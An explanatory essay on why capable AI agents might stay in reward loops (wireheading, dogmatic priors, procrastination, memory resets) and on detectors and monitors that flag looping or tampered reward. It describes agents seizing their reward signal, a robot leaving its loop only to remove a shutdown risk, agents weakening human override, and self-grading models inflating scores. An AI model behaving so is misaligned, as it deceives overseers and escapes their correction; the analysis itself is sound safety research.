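Häggström adds that a more intelligent agent is less likely to accept false statements, such as the claim that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" means "more reward" to the agent, then "it would be better to stop" is false, and a more intelligent agent would be less likely to believe it. Häggström compares a machine this single-minded to a heroin addict who robs his mother to pay for the next shot.

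The strongest reply to Häggström is that "better" might have a meaning that doesn't depend on anyone's goal. This could lead the agent out of its loop only if there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and learning them would compel it to act on them. Häggström doubts that all three conditions hold but doesn't rule it out, and admits that the case for stable goals is slightly circular because it assumes such goals are possible. Even if all three conditions hold, the agent would leave only if staying in the loop were morally wrong.

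### Does a capable agent have one fixed goal?

Step 1 assumes that a single goal ranks the agent's options. Armstrong's post *Superintelligence and wireheading* describes how this assumption could fail. Suppose one part of the agent suggests plans, another predicts their results, a third rates those results by a goal about the world, and a fourth picks the plan with the highest rating. If the fourth part becomes very good at this, it might choose actions that make the third give higher ratings in future, or even rewire the third part. The fourth part would then have wireheaded, even though the agent as a whole was meant to pursue a goal about the world.

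Eurisko is again a small example, which Yampolskiy takes from Omohundro. The program rated its rules by how often they contributed to good results. One rule only looked for highly rated rules and listed itself as one of their proposers. It earned a very high rating without contributing anything.

A commenter on Armstrong's post asked why anyone would train the deciding part to raise the ratings of future decisions, when its task is to make the present one well. This objection holds for a part that has only one choice to make at a time, but not for a part that training rewards for high ratings over a long period, because that part would have its own reason to influence the ratings. A goal about the world therefore protects the whole agent only if no capable part of it pursues high ratings instead.

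Other critics doubt that advanced AI will have a fixed goal at all. In *wrapper-minds are the enemy*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2022) calls an agent a "wrapper-mind" if a fixed goal directs all its thinking. People don't seem to work like this. They can come to love things they once knew nothing about, lose a faith and find it again, and change their minds in conversation. If human intelligence doesn't need a fixed goal, machine intelligence might not either. An agent that could revise its goals might one day get tired of a loop.

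In the comments, Vladimir Nesov agrees that human values are not like this, but expects people or human-like AIs to build fixed-goal agents eventually, because such agents are best at achieving things. Alex Turner sees little evidence for that. *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* argues from training instead. It starts from the idea that each correction to an agent tends to make later corrections smaller. If training is varied enough, it might keep correcting the agent until the agent pursues exactly what is rewarded. But an agent that pursued something closely correlated with reward could need just as few corrections, so we can't tell from this which goal training would produce.

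A goal that can change won't necessarily change for the better. Donald Hobson, another commenter on nostalgebraist's post, imagines a paperclip maximiser that switches to staples if it ever sees a walrus wearing a hat. Similarly, an agent with changeable goals might leave one loop and enter another. For it to leave because it noticed it was repeating itself, its goals would have to change in response to the repetition, not just to any event.

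### Turner's case that trained agents won't want reward

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner accepts that some agents would seek reward but denies that training normally produces them. Reward strengthens whatever thoughts led to it. When you eat pizza with friends, the thoughts that led to the reward are mostly about the friends, the shop and the slice in front of you, not about reward.

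Imagine a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot learns to notice rubbish and pick it up. Later it works out what the button does. It can predict that pressing the button would strengthen its tendency to press it, so that in future it would press buttons and leave the rubbish on the floor. Because it wants to put rubbish in the bin, it decides not to press the button. Turner thinks most people avoid wireheading for the same reason, because it would harm what they care about.

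This robot reasons like the realistic agent with a goal about the world, so Turner's case is consistent with the formal theory about what such an agent would do. The disagreement is about which goal a trained agent ends up with.

Turner allows for several exceptions. AIXI would seek reward because it is defined to do so. Some learning algorithms are guaranteed to find the policy with the most reward, provided they explore everything, so they would find even a drug on the other side of the world. An agent that pressed the button by chance early in its training might also learn to seek it out, so Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the agent understands its effects. Olds's rats had no such protection, because they received the current before they could know what the lever would do to them.

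Turner later limited the essay to training methods that adjust an agent's behavior directly, without having it plan with a model of the world. Turner also noted in it that the analysis did not yet cover systems that learn from text before reinforcement learning begins, as today's language models do. These models learn about rewards and graders from that text, so they already have thoughts about reward that training can strengthen. The late o3 checkpoint's sensitivity to its grader suggests that training can do this, but not that o3 valued reward for its own sake, which is what Turner's claim is about.

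### What would make it leave

An agent with several goals may leave a loop that serves only one of them, depending on how it combines their scores. Suppose a robot has eight hours to divide between its dustbin loop and watering the plants. If an hour in the loop is always worth 1 and an hour of watering 0.9, it never waters the plants. If instead $x$ hours of either activity are worth $\sqrt{x}$, each extra hour of an activity adds less than the one before, and the robot does best with four hours of each. A second goal doesn't help if the robot can falsify both scores.

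Doubt about the goal gives the robot a reason to stop and ask. Suppose its loop is worth 10 if it has understood its task correctly and −40 if it hasn't, and asking its owner costs 1. If the answer will be reliable and the robot will stop if it is wrong, asking pays whenever the chance of a misunderstanding is above 2.5 percent:

$$40\,p_{\text{wrong}} > 1 \;\Rightarrow\; p_{\text{wrong}} > 0.025$$

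In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) argues that an agent that considers its goal settled has a reason to weaken people's power to override it, while an agent that is unsure of its goal prefers to defer to them, as long as its doubts are well calibrated and the people act rationally. For the dustbin robot to have this reason to defer, its score must depend on what its owner wants. Merely knowing that the owner disapproves would not change its score.

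How the agent learns also matters. Everitt and colleagues note that a realistic agent will want to stop learning if each lesson replaces its utility function, because the next function might work against the present one. The agent doesn't have this reason to stop if its goal from the start is to do whatever its owner wants and it uses the lessons only to find out what that is.

A deadline can lead an agent to leave a loop if something better is available outside it, as with the agent at the junction. But a robot that holds its reward signal at the maximum has nothing better to go to, so a deadline alone gives it no reason to leave.

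A threat to the loop can also make an agent leave it. This is one of the few cases in which an agent serves its present goal by replacing it. Häggström imagines that a more powerful AI captures a paperclip maximiser and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. The captor will build and maintain a heap of $10^{17}$ paperclips if the maximiser obeys, but will destroy the maximiser and every paperclip the captor finds if it refuses. The maximiser rewrites its goal because that leads to more paperclips, unless it reasons in a way that rules out giving in to threats.

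A threat would usually make an agent leave its loop only temporarily. Suppose a robot collects 1 point per step in its loop, with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, but has a 1 percent chance at each step of being shut down for good. Staying is worth about 50 points. If the robot could remove the danger by spending 20 steps outside the loop, with no reward and no risk of shutdown during that time, leaving would be worth about 82. The robot would therefore leave, remove the danger and return to the loop.

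## Can false beliefs or lost memory keep a capable agent in a loop?

An agent can also stay in a loop that scores badly by its own goal. It may wrongly expect something worse outside, rely on its later self to act, trust a faulty signal, or lose its memory each round. Faster or deeper planning does not necessarily free it.

### A disaster that the agent never risks

Suppose a cleaning robot can earn at most 1 point per step. It circles its kitchen for an average of 0.3 points per step, although cleaning the whole flat would earn 0.9. The robot is almost sure that if it ever leaves the kitchen, it will never earn another point, so it stays and never learns that leaving is harmless.

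Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that this can happen even to AIXI, the ideal agent described earlier. AIXI's prior, the set of probabilities it starts with, gives higher probability to worlds that a shorter program can describe. But a program's length depends on the programming language. In a suitably chosen language, a very short program describes a world that runs normally until the robot leaves the kitchen and then never gives any reward again. Leike and Hutter call the resulting prior dogmatic.

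Their theorem covers any routine $\pi$ that a computer could follow and any number $\varepsilon$ above zero. Let $\xi$ be an ordinary AIXI prior, and let $V$ be an expected return scaled so that 1 is the maximum. There is then another prior $\xi'$, which still gives every computable world some probability, such that after any history $h$ in which the agent has kept to the routine,

$$V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h) > \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \pi(h) \text{ is the only best action under } \xi'$$

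To build this prior, Leike and Hutter mix the ordinary one with an imagined world $\nu$:

$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

While the agent follows the routine, $\nu$ produces exactly what $\xi$ predicts. Once the agent departs from it, $\nu$ gives a reward of 0 forever. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the agent assigns a probability of about 91 percent to $\nu$ and about 9 percent to everything else. Leaving the kitchen is therefore worth at most 0.09, even if the rest of the flat gives the maximum reward, while staying is worth 0.3.

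No amount of time in the kitchen changes these odds. By Bayes' rule, an observation $o$ shifts the odds between two hypotheses only if one of them predicted it better:

$$\frac{P(\nu \mid o)}{P(\xi \mid o)} = \frac{P(\nu)}{P(\xi)} \times \frac{P(o \mid \nu)}{P(o \mid \xi)}$$

The last fraction is always 1 here, so the odds are still ten to one after a million rounds. AIXI's estimate of what its own routine will earn converges to the truth, and it can end up predicting everything it sees correctly while still being wrong about actions it never tries.

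Leike and Hutter extend the result from AIXI to Bayesian reinforcement learners in general, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adapts the proof to a wider range of environment classes. A dogmatic prior can keep an agent in any loop with an expected reward above zero. It can also keep the agent in a routine that predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, when tossing a coin would get half the bits right.

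A threat of lasting punishment doesn't trap every agent. An agent that cares only about its next reward can ignore the threat. An agent can also break out of its routine if it expects the routine to earn less than $\varepsilon$, because it then has little to lose. An agent that knows it can always get from any state to any other has no permanent disaster to fear, and if its planning horizon keeps growing, it eventually does as well as possible.

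The theorem shows that such priors exist, but not that a real agent is likely to have one. Leike and Hutter regard the odd programming language as unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural one. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the odd language needs at most four extra bits to imitate the ordinary one, so banning languages that require long programs to describe ordinary worlds would not exclude it.

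A designer could instead make the agent explore by having it sometimes try actions it considers bad. One such variant of AIXI comes to perform as well as possible on average, whatever its prior. But it has to take actions it believes are probably very harmful or dangerous, and some of them will be as bad as it expects.

### The button that can wait until tomorrow

In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky described an agent that never acts because it trusts its later self to do so, a problem he called the procrastination paradox. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) gives a version with a button. The agent's goal is for the button to be pressed at some point, no matter when. Each day it can press the button or wait. If it waits, it faces the same choice the next day with the same program.

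- **Monday.** The agent considers waiting. It reasons that on Tuesday it will either press the button or have found a proof that the button will get pressed anyway. It trusts its own proofs, so the button gets pressed in both cases. It waits.
- **Tuesday.** The agent finds the same argument, with Wednesday in place of Tuesday, and waits again.
- **Day 1,000.** Nothing in the argument has changed, so the agent waits.

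The agent never presses the button, because each day it reasons that it can leave the job to the next day, and there is no day on which it has to stop postponing.

The junction agent described earlier also kept postponing its task, but it collected more reward by doing so, whereas the button agent gains nothing by waiting and fails completely by its own standard. A diary would not necessarily help, because the agent could read about any number of missed days and still believe that the button will get pressed eventually. An agent that judged itself by its record would do better. After 1,000 missed days, Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rule for estimating chances from past cases, would put the chance of a press on the next day at 1 in 1,002.

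The formal version depends on how far the agent trusts its own proofs. Suppose it reasons in a logical system $T$ and accepts, for every statement $\varphi$,

$$\text{if } T \text{ proves } \varphi, \text{ then } \varphi \text{ is true}$$

The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that a system like this can prove "if I can prove $\varphi$, then $\varphi$ is true" only if it can already prove $\varphi$. If the agent accepts that sentence for every $\varphi$, it can prove everything, including that 0 equals 1 and that waiting is fine.

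Without this self-trust, an agent cannot approve a later version of itself that uses the same logic, even when the change is obviously safe. This problem is called the Löbian obstacle. In the button example, it happens to help because the agent can't prove that waiting is safe, so it presses the button.

Fallenstein and Soares discuss two partial solutions. In the first, the agent uses a stack of logical systems, each of which trusts the one below it, so an agent that starts at level seven can approve only seven rewrites. In the second, each system trusts the next in an endless sequence, but only for a limited class of statements, such as "the AI does not destroy the world before time $t$". This agent can approve rewrites indefinitely. Research on the problem has continued. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) proposes two logics of knowledge and belief that avoid the obstacle,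 and Demski, in *Understanding Trust*, studies which properties persist when agents that maximise expected utility can modify themselves.

The paradox also arises when agents use probabilities instead of formal proof, as in the Alignment Forum post *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*. Let $p_i$ be the probability that agent $i$ or a later one presses the button. Agent $i$ has to press if $p_{i+1}$ is below 1, and otherwise it may press or not. If some $p_i$ were below 1, then $p_{i+1}$ would be too, so agent $i$ would press, making $p_i$ equal to 1, a contradiction. Every $p_i$ must therefore be 1. But then no agent has to press, so all of them can be certain of a press that never happens.

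The paradox arises only if the agent has an endless future and loses nothing by waiting. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, pressing the button now is worth 1 and pressing it later is worth at most 0.99, so the agent presses now, whatever it expects its later self to do. With a deadline, it can put the job off only until the last day. One commenter on the post doubts that an agent could keep leaving the job to its later self forever in real life. For a machine that will eventually wear out, the realistic danger is a long delay rather than a permanent loop. But the example shows that an agent can follow its own rules of reasoning perfectly and still never do its only task.

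### A reward signal that the agent can't check

A robot may want to do what is truly valuable and use its reward signal only as evidence of what that is. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues asked whether such an agent could learn what is valuable from a faulty signal. In their model, each state has a true reward and an observed reward, both between 0 and 1, which can differ if the state is corrupt. In one example, a house robot steps into the shower and short-circuits its reward sensor, which then shows the maximum reward.

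Suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0 in the kitchen. If it knows nothing about how the sensor can fail, it can't rule out either of these explanations:

| Explanation | True reward in the shower | True reward in the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor is right in both rooms | 1 | 0 |
| The sensor is wrong in both rooms | 0 | 1 |

If the robot spends $k$ of its next 100 steps in the shower, it earns $k$ true points under the first explanation and $100-k$ under the second. Compared with the best it could have done, it loses $100-k$ points under the first and $k$ under the second. These losses add up to 100, so its worst-case loss is at least 50. Always staying in the shower risks losing all 100 points, and so does always staying in the kitchen.

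Everitt and colleagues prove the same for any number of states, in what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. If the true rewards and the corruption could be anything, no way of acting has a worst-case loss less than half that of the worst way of acting:

$$\text{worst-case loss}(\pi) \;\geq\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\max_{\pi'}\,\text{worst-case loss}(\pi')$$

The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror image in which every true reward $r$ becomes $1-r$ and the corruption changes so that the agent's observations stay the same. Greater intelligence therefore doesn't help the agent tell which of the two worlds it is in.

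They acknowledge that this result is unsurprising, because a signal carries no information if there is no limit on how it can be wrong. They therefore made the problem much easier by assuming that only a few states could be corrupt, the environment had no traps, the agent could stay in any state, and high true rewards were common. In the worst case, an agent designed to maximize true reward still did as badly as one designed to maximize observed reward. With ten potentially corrupt states, both could lose 0.9 points per step forever. After exploring, the agent designed to maximize true reward typically settled on the state that looked best given its evidence, but it could not determine whether that state was corrupt.

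A goal about the world therefore gives an agent a reason to leave a state that only seems to satisfy the goal, but doesn't enable the agent to recognise such a state. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns a state's reward only while it is in that state, so if a corrupt state exaggerates its own reward, the agent has no other evidence to check that reward against.

The agent can escape this problem if it can learn about a state from somewhere else. Suppose the robot knows that its readings are faulty in at most one of two rooms. Everitt and colleagues compare what it can conclude in two cases:

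| What the robot can observe | In the kitchen | In the hall | Possible true rewards (kitchen, hall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the room it is in | Kitchen 0 | Hall 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
| Both rooms from either room | Kitchen 0, hall 1 | Kitchen 0, hall 1 | (0, 1) |

In the second case, any other answer would mean that the readings were faulty in both rooms, and the robot knows that at most one room gives faulty readings. If the two readings disagreed, it would need a reading from a third room to tell which was right. For example, the sensor may show a reward of 1 for the shower when the robot stands in it, but 0 from both the kitchen and the hall. The kitchen and hall readings can't both be wrong, so the reward is 0.

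The agent can learn every true reward in a finite time if at most $q$ states are corrupt and it can observe each state's reward from more than $2q$ states, or from one that it knows to be safe. These observations could come, for example, from a person's occasional careful evaluation or from stories about what people value.

The agent still has to know either the limit $q$ or which state is safe. If every reading were wrong in a consistent way, the readings would agree as well as correct ones do. The majority vote also works only if the fault depends on where the robot is. An owner who wrongly believes that standing in the shower is useful would give the same wrong answer in every room.

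### Starting again with no memory

A complete reset can also keep an agent in a loop. Suppose a cleaning robot lives in a computer simulation that restores a saved copy of everything at midnight, including the flat, the dust, the battery and the robot's memory. The simulation follows fixed rules, with no chance events and no outside input. If $x_t$ is its complete state at step $t$ and $F$ is the rule that produces the next state, then

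$$x_{t+1} = F(x_t), \qquad x_T = x_0 \;\Rightarrow\; x_{T+1} = F(x_T) = F(x_0) = x_1$$

The same step applies to $x_{T+2}$ and every later state, so once the complete state returns, every day is the same as the first.

Even without a reset, any such system with a finite number of states must eventually revisit one, because it runs out of new ones. This rarely matters in practice, because even a 300-bit memory has about $2 \times 10^{90}$ possible states, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. But with a reset, the first repetition can come as soon as the next morning.

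The robot may still work out that it is in a loop. Suppose that at three o'clock it examines its own design and thinks, "I am looping." That thought is part of the robot's state at that time, so it recurs at three o'clock every day. If the thought led the robot to prevent the reset, the robot would have done so on the first day, and the day would not have repeated.

The robot also has this thought on the first day, before anything has repeated. It may correctly infer from its design that the day will repeat, but it can't tell whether this is the first pass or the four-hundredth. This is true however intelligent the robot is, if the complete state returns. A more capable robot might find a way to stop the reset on the first day.

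A counter that the reset does not affect would change this. If an eight-bit counter goes up by one each midnight, the complete state, including the counter, repeats only after 256 days, when the counter returns to zero. The robot can then do something different on pass 100, but only if it can read the counter and its program responds to the number. The robot that keeps emptying its dustbin could read "200" and carry on, because its goal still favors the loop.

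Many things can act as a counter. If someone wipes a physical robot's memory every night, its brushes still wear down and dust still gathers behind the sofa, so its complete state and surroundings are never quite the same. Random events can also break the repetition, but only if the reset doesn't restore their source to the same state. An ordinary random-number program restarted from the same saved state produces the same numbers again. If a truly random event gave the robot a 1 percent chance of leaving its routine each day, the robot would still have a 37 percent chance of repeating the same day 100 times. Without a memory of leaving, it could also return to the routine later.

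A larger machine can test whether a machine with $b$ bits of memory and no outside input will loop forever by running a copy of it for $2^b$ steps. If the copy hasn't stopped by then, it has revisited a state and will never stop. The smaller machine generally can't run this test on itself, because the step count alone would fill its memory. The halting problem doesn't rule out this test. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop, but his result concerns programs with unlimited memory.

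An agent can also prove that some programs never stop, such as one whose only instruction is to go back to the start. Turing's result rules out only a test that predicts, for every agent with unlimited memory, whether the agent will ever leave its routine. Suppose a robot cleans the kitchen while running a program in the background, and leaves only when the program stops. A test that could predict whether the robot leaves, for every such program, would solve the halting problem. This limit on prediction doesn't affect whether a robot that has detected its loop has a reason to leave.

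*Synthetic Samsara* (2025) takes the idea of a reset much further, describing hypothetical advanced AI systems that periodically lose their memories and rediscover who they are. Samsara is the cycle of death and rebirth in Indian religions. The paper suggests that forgetting might be necessary for creativity and describes remembering as an act of liberation.

This is philosophical speculation, as the paper acknowledges, and not evidence that AI systems will behave this way. The reset argument also limits the idea, because after a complete reset in a deterministic world, the system would rediscover the same identity in the same way every time. A cycle can produce something new only if something differs from the previous cycle, such as a surviving record or a random event.

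### Can a closed loop judge itself?

In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) describe a more general failure they call frame lock-in, in which a loop works well by its own measures but pursues an objective that is no longer worth pursuing. They argue that noticing this requires "a vantage point outside the loop's own criteria", which a closed loop lacks.

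They consider three other failures that can be detected from inside. In one, the self-confirming loop, a model grades its own answers, so the same biases affect the answers and the grades. If the reward rises with the model's confidence, training strengthens the mistakes the model is surest about. The small model that learned to praise a draft it had never written was in a similar loop.

Chen and colleagues expect such failures to show up in quantities that the loop already tracks. This seems too optimistic for self-confirming loops. The system could detect that its reward follows its confidence, but it couldn't tell a confident mistake from a confident correct answer without an independent check.

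*The Mirror Loop* (2025) studied what happens when a model keeps processing its own outputs without outside evidence. Chen and colleagues report that models from three providers criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds, and that the amount of new information per round fell by 55 percent. A single verification step in the third round raised it again. The decline alone doesn't show that a model is stuck, since a model also stops changing its answer when the answer is correct.

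A loop can be open even if no people are in it. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, call a loop epistemically closed to the extent that the same family of models supplies its training targets, evidence and evaluators, with no independent sign of what is correct. A chess program that learns by playing against itself generates all its own games, but the rules still determine who wins.

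They also correct an earlier claim, which Chen and colleagues repeat, that a self-training loop must degenerate if its share of outside data shrinks towards zero. In a simple model, each generation mixes a share $\alpha$ of correct outside data with the previous generation's output, which multiplies the remaining error by $(1-\alpha)$. If the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, only 1 percent of the original error is left after 99 generations. If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, at least half of it always remains. The share can therefore shrink towards zero without the loop degenerating, provided that the sum of the shares grows without limit.

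One self-improving system did detect that its own measure had become unreliable. *A-Evolve-Training* (2026) describes an automated loop that adjusted the later training of a 30-billion-parameter model. Some of its changes raised an internal score to record highs without improving results on an external target, so the loop stopped relying on the internal score as a guide. It could do this because it could compare the score with results on the external target. People had chosen that target, and the loop did not have to judge whether it was worth pursuing.

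Chen and colleagues' claim is about objectives, and it holds only partly for agents trapped by false beliefs or lost memory. It fits the case of a corrupted reward signal best, because the robot in the shower needs evidence that the shower can't distort. But the robot can get this evidence from its own visits to other rooms. It can't work out the maximum number of faulty rooms from its readings alone.

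The robot needs a record that survives a complete reset, which could be a counter inside its own body. The button agent doesn't need outside evidence because it has all the relevant facts on Monday, and its mistake is in how it reasons about its later self. Löb's theorem does impose a limit that resembles the missing vantage point, since a consistent agent of this kind can't prove in general that its own proofs are sound.

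Even outside information isn't enough to correct the agent with a dogmatic prior. Suppose a visitor truthfully tells the robot that the hall is safe. In the world the robot fears, everything stays normal until the robot itself breaks its routine, so the visitor would say the same thing there. Because both hypotheses predict the message equally well, the robot still assigns a 91 percent probability to the world it fears. If it instead feared that the hall floor was electrified, the belief would be easier to correct, because the robot could watch the visitor walk across the floor.

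## Which indirect signs would reveal a loop?

Some agents repeat a loop while failing by their own standard, like a robot that drives at the same locked door all day and earns nothing. Others succeed by a corrupted measure, like a robot that gets a perfect score by feeding itself pictures of clean rooms. Researchers have tested several detectors on the first kind of agent. They have done much less testing on the second kind, for which some of the usual signs don't work at all.

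### Repeated states

If the complete state of an agent and its surroundings determines what comes next, one exact repetition of that state proves that the agent will repeat the same cycle forever. A method usually credited to the computer scientist Robert Floyd finds such a repetition without storing the whole history. Two pointers start at the beginning of the sequence of states, and one moves one state at a time while the other moves two. If they later land on the same state, the sequence contains a loop.

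Suppose the cleaning robot passes through states A to E and then returns to C:

$$A \to B \to C \to D \to E \to C \to D \to E \to \dots$$

| Step | Slow pointer | Fast pointer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | A |
| 1 | B | C |
| 2 | C | E |
| 3 | D | D |

The pointers meet at D after three steps. Once both are inside the loop, they must meet, because the fast pointer gains one state per step on the slow one and can't jump over it. To find where the loop begins, we move one pointer back to A, leave the other at D, and advance both one state at a time. They reach B and E, and then both reach C, where the loop starts. Counting the steps from C back to C gives the loop's length, which is three states.

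The fast pointer has to look ahead, so Floyd's method needs a recorded log or a simulation. Richard Brent's 1980 variant suits a robot that is still running. It saves one state, compares every new state with it, and replaces the saved state with the current one at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Here it saves E at step 4 and finds E again at step 7.

Both methods fail when states nearly repeat but never match exactly. If the state includes the battery level, the robot may return to C with 80 percent charge, then 79, then 78, and no two of those states match. If the state includes the date and time, it can never repeat. A designer can leave the battery and the clock out of the comparison, but then a match no longer proves that the loop will last, because the falling battery level might end it.

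### Repeated calls in language-model agents

Nobody can record the complete state of the world around a language-model agent, so researchers compare what the agent did and what came back. Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, studied agents that work through tool calls, which are requests to a program such as a search function. If $a_t$ is the call at step $t$ and $o_t$ the result, then step $t$ is a looping action when

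$$(a_t, o_t) = (a_i, o_i) \quad \text{for some earlier step } i < t$$

The detector ignores spacing and the order of a call's arguments, but the results must be identical. The loop rate is the share of runs with at least one looping action.

Checking whether an agent repeats an action and gets the same result is a very sensitive test for a loop. In one run, an agent counting groups of servers on a grid asked for the next unvisited server three times and got the same coordinates each time, because it had not marked that server as visited. It later marked the server, which ended the loop. OpenHands, a platform for coding agents, flags an agent as stuck only after the same action has brought the same result four times, so it would not have flagged this run.

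On CodeGym, a collection of coding problems turned into tool-use tasks, the small open model Qwen3-8B looped in 29 percent of runs when it could see its full history. When the software summarised older steps to save space, the rate rose to 57 percent. Looping runs failed more often than other runs in all six models the researchers compared. Qwen3-8B failed in 85 percent of its looping runs and 68 percent of the others. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 48 and 12 percent, so more than half of its looping runs still succeeded.

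Looping may be a symptom of failure more than a cause of it. Chen, Singh and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to prefer the action that had later got it out of a loop over the action that had repeated itself. The loop rate fell from 57 to 6 percent and the average run from 15 steps to fewer than 5, but task success rose only from 25.1 to 25.9 percent. At points where the original model had looped, the trained one was much more likely to submit an answer, which ends the loop whether or not the answer is right. The same training raised the success rates of two larger Qwen models by about 7 percentage points, so loops had probably been causing some of their failures.

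The main false alarm is a repeated call made for a good reason. In the runs with summaries, about 30 percent of Qwen3-8B's repeated calls returned something new, which is why the detector compares results as well as actions. An agent checking whether a download has finished can still trigger a false alarm, because it may correctly repeat the check ten times and get "not yet" each time.

Looser matching catches near-repeats but can also raise false alarms. Chen, Singh and colleagues also counted near-duplicates, such as calls to the same tool with slightly different arguments. With the full history available, these appeared in 76 percent of tasks, and more often in solved tasks than in failed ones. An alarm based on them would mostly have interrupted agents that were making progress. Exact loops were associated with 1.6 times the usual odds of failure. Repeated calls that returned new results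 were associated with even higher odds, twice the usual, perhaps because hard tasks take longer and leave more time for repeats of every kind.

### How much of a run goes round

The loop rate treats a run with one repeated call like a run with fifty. *TIDE* (2026), a set of measures for language-model agents, instead counts the share of actions spent going round. It defines a cycle as a path that leaves a state and returns to it, with no smaller cycle inside. An action that changes nothing is also a cycle. A cycle counts as a loop only if the agent has just been through the same one:

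$$\text{loop ratio} = \frac{\text{actions in immediately repeated cycles}}{\text{all actions}}$$

Suppose a robot goes from the hall to the kitchen and back three times during a run of 20 moves. The first trip isn't counted, since a robot may have good reason to turn back once. The other two trips take four moves, so the loop ratio is 20 percent. Because of this allowance, an agent can alternate between two different cycles for the whole run and score zero.

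The researchers tested 17 models in five environments. In FrozenLake, a game of crossing a grid without falling into a hole, Mistral-7B spent 63 percent of its actions in loops and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.2 percent. *TIDE* reports that larger models from the same family consistently loop less, but its results contain exceptions, such as Qwen3, whose share of looping actions in FrozenLake rose from 32 percent with 4 billion parameters to 38 percent with 30 billion. Strong models with near-zero shares can still repeat themselves. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a newer model, made at least one redundant call in about a third of its CodeGym runs with summaries, but it would still score close to zero on *TIDE*'s measure if those repeats were isolated.

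Exact matching would not work for agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen, because a clock or a blinking cursor changes the picture. *TIDE* therefore uses an image model to turn each screenshot into a list of numbers and treats two screens as the same state if their similarity is at least 0.999. The threshold has to be that strict because a small error message may be the only change on the screen, and the agent may need it.

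### No progress on an outside measure

Repetition matters less if the agent is getting closer to its goal. If $d_t$ is the remaining distance at step $t$, average progress over $H$ steps is

$$\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}(d_{t-1}-d_t) = \frac{d_0-d_H}{H}$$

Everything in the middle cancels, so a robot that rushes about and ends where it began scores zero.

Howard (2025), in *The Irrational Machine*, combines this measure with two others in a test for what he calls a perseveration loop. A monitor raises the alarm when all three of these hold over a recent stretch of steps:

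- the agent's positions repeat with a period of three or less, for longer than a brief moment;
- average progress is below a small threshold;
- a large share of its steps return to places it has just visited.

His simplest example is a robot that always moves to the neighbouring square with the lowest fear value. From square A, the neighbours have values of 0.3, 0.9 and 0.9, so it moves to the 0.3 square, B. From B, the neighbours have values of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1, and the 0.1 square is A, so it goes back. It will move between A and B forever, and all three conditions will hold.

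The combination should give fewer false alarms than repetition alone, but it is only a proposal. Howard gives no values for the thresholds, and the paper's one simulation tests robots that avoid places where they once had a bad experience, which is a different problem. Because of the limit of three, the alarm would also miss most reward loops, such as a robot taking forty moves to empty its dustbin and clean up the mess.

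For longer, less regular wandering, Howard proposes other signs that don't require an exact repeat: little progress, many turns, frequent returns to the same areas, and more energy use than planned. A long detour round a wall could still cause a false alarm, because the robot has to move away from the goal before approaching it.

A lack of progress doesn't reveal its cause either. Howard recalls a drive in the Czech Republic on which the satnav kept directing the car back to a closed motorway, and the signs kept forcing it off. The satnav had an out-of-date map and no way to learn from being turned away, but from above, the driver would have looked indecisive.

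*TIDE* measures progress across many tasks at once. It takes the share of tasks that a model has solved within $t$ turns and averages that share over all turns up to a fixed limit. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both solved 80.7 percent of a set of household tasks, but they scored 59.0 and 62.9 because Gemini solved its tasks sooner. When the share stops rising, extra turns have stopped helping, but this doesn't show which runs are stuck.

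Each of these cases depends on a measure of progress that the agent doesn't set. OpenAI's racing boat scored very well but made no progress along the course.

### Reward that is high, flat and fully predicted

An agent that has taken over its reward signal may show no sign of trouble in its score. But the score may be suspiciously smooth. Many learning agents keep an estimate $V(s)$ of the return they expect from each state, and compare it with what happens:

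$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

The prediction error, $\delta_t$, is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value of the current state. If an agent has fixed its reward at 1 and γ = 0.99, every state is worth 100, so the error is 1 + 99 − 100 = 0 at every step. A monitor could look for a long stretch in which reward stays near its maximum and hardly varies, and the prediction error stays near zero.

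A high, steady and predictable reward can also come from good work, as when a robot earns a point for every minute the flat is clean and nobody there makes a mess. An observer can tell good work from a loop by disturbing the flat. If the owner spills flour on the floor, the reward will drop until the robot has cleaned it up, unless the reward no longer depends on the floor.

This sign comes more from theory than from tested detectors, although the reward of Aslanides's wireheading agent did go flat once the agent stepped on the blue square. A monitor that relied on this sign would miss the dustbin robot, whose reward jumps from 0 to 1 once per round. The robot's prediction error might still be close to zero, but the robot would pass the flour test because it does get its points for cleaning floors.

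### Reward that disagrees with independent measures

A more direct sign is a gap between the agent's reward and another measure of the same work. Africa and Ting's experiment with self-grading models comes close to testing for this gap, because the researchers knew which models controlled their own reward.

Those models overrated their summaries most, but the others overrated theirs too, and an alarm set at a gap of 0.5 would have gone off for both groups. Part of the gap probably came from the outside score, which is lower for a good summary if its wording differs from the reference. Comparing the gap with that of a similar agent that can't affect its reward is therefore safer than picking a threshold in advance.

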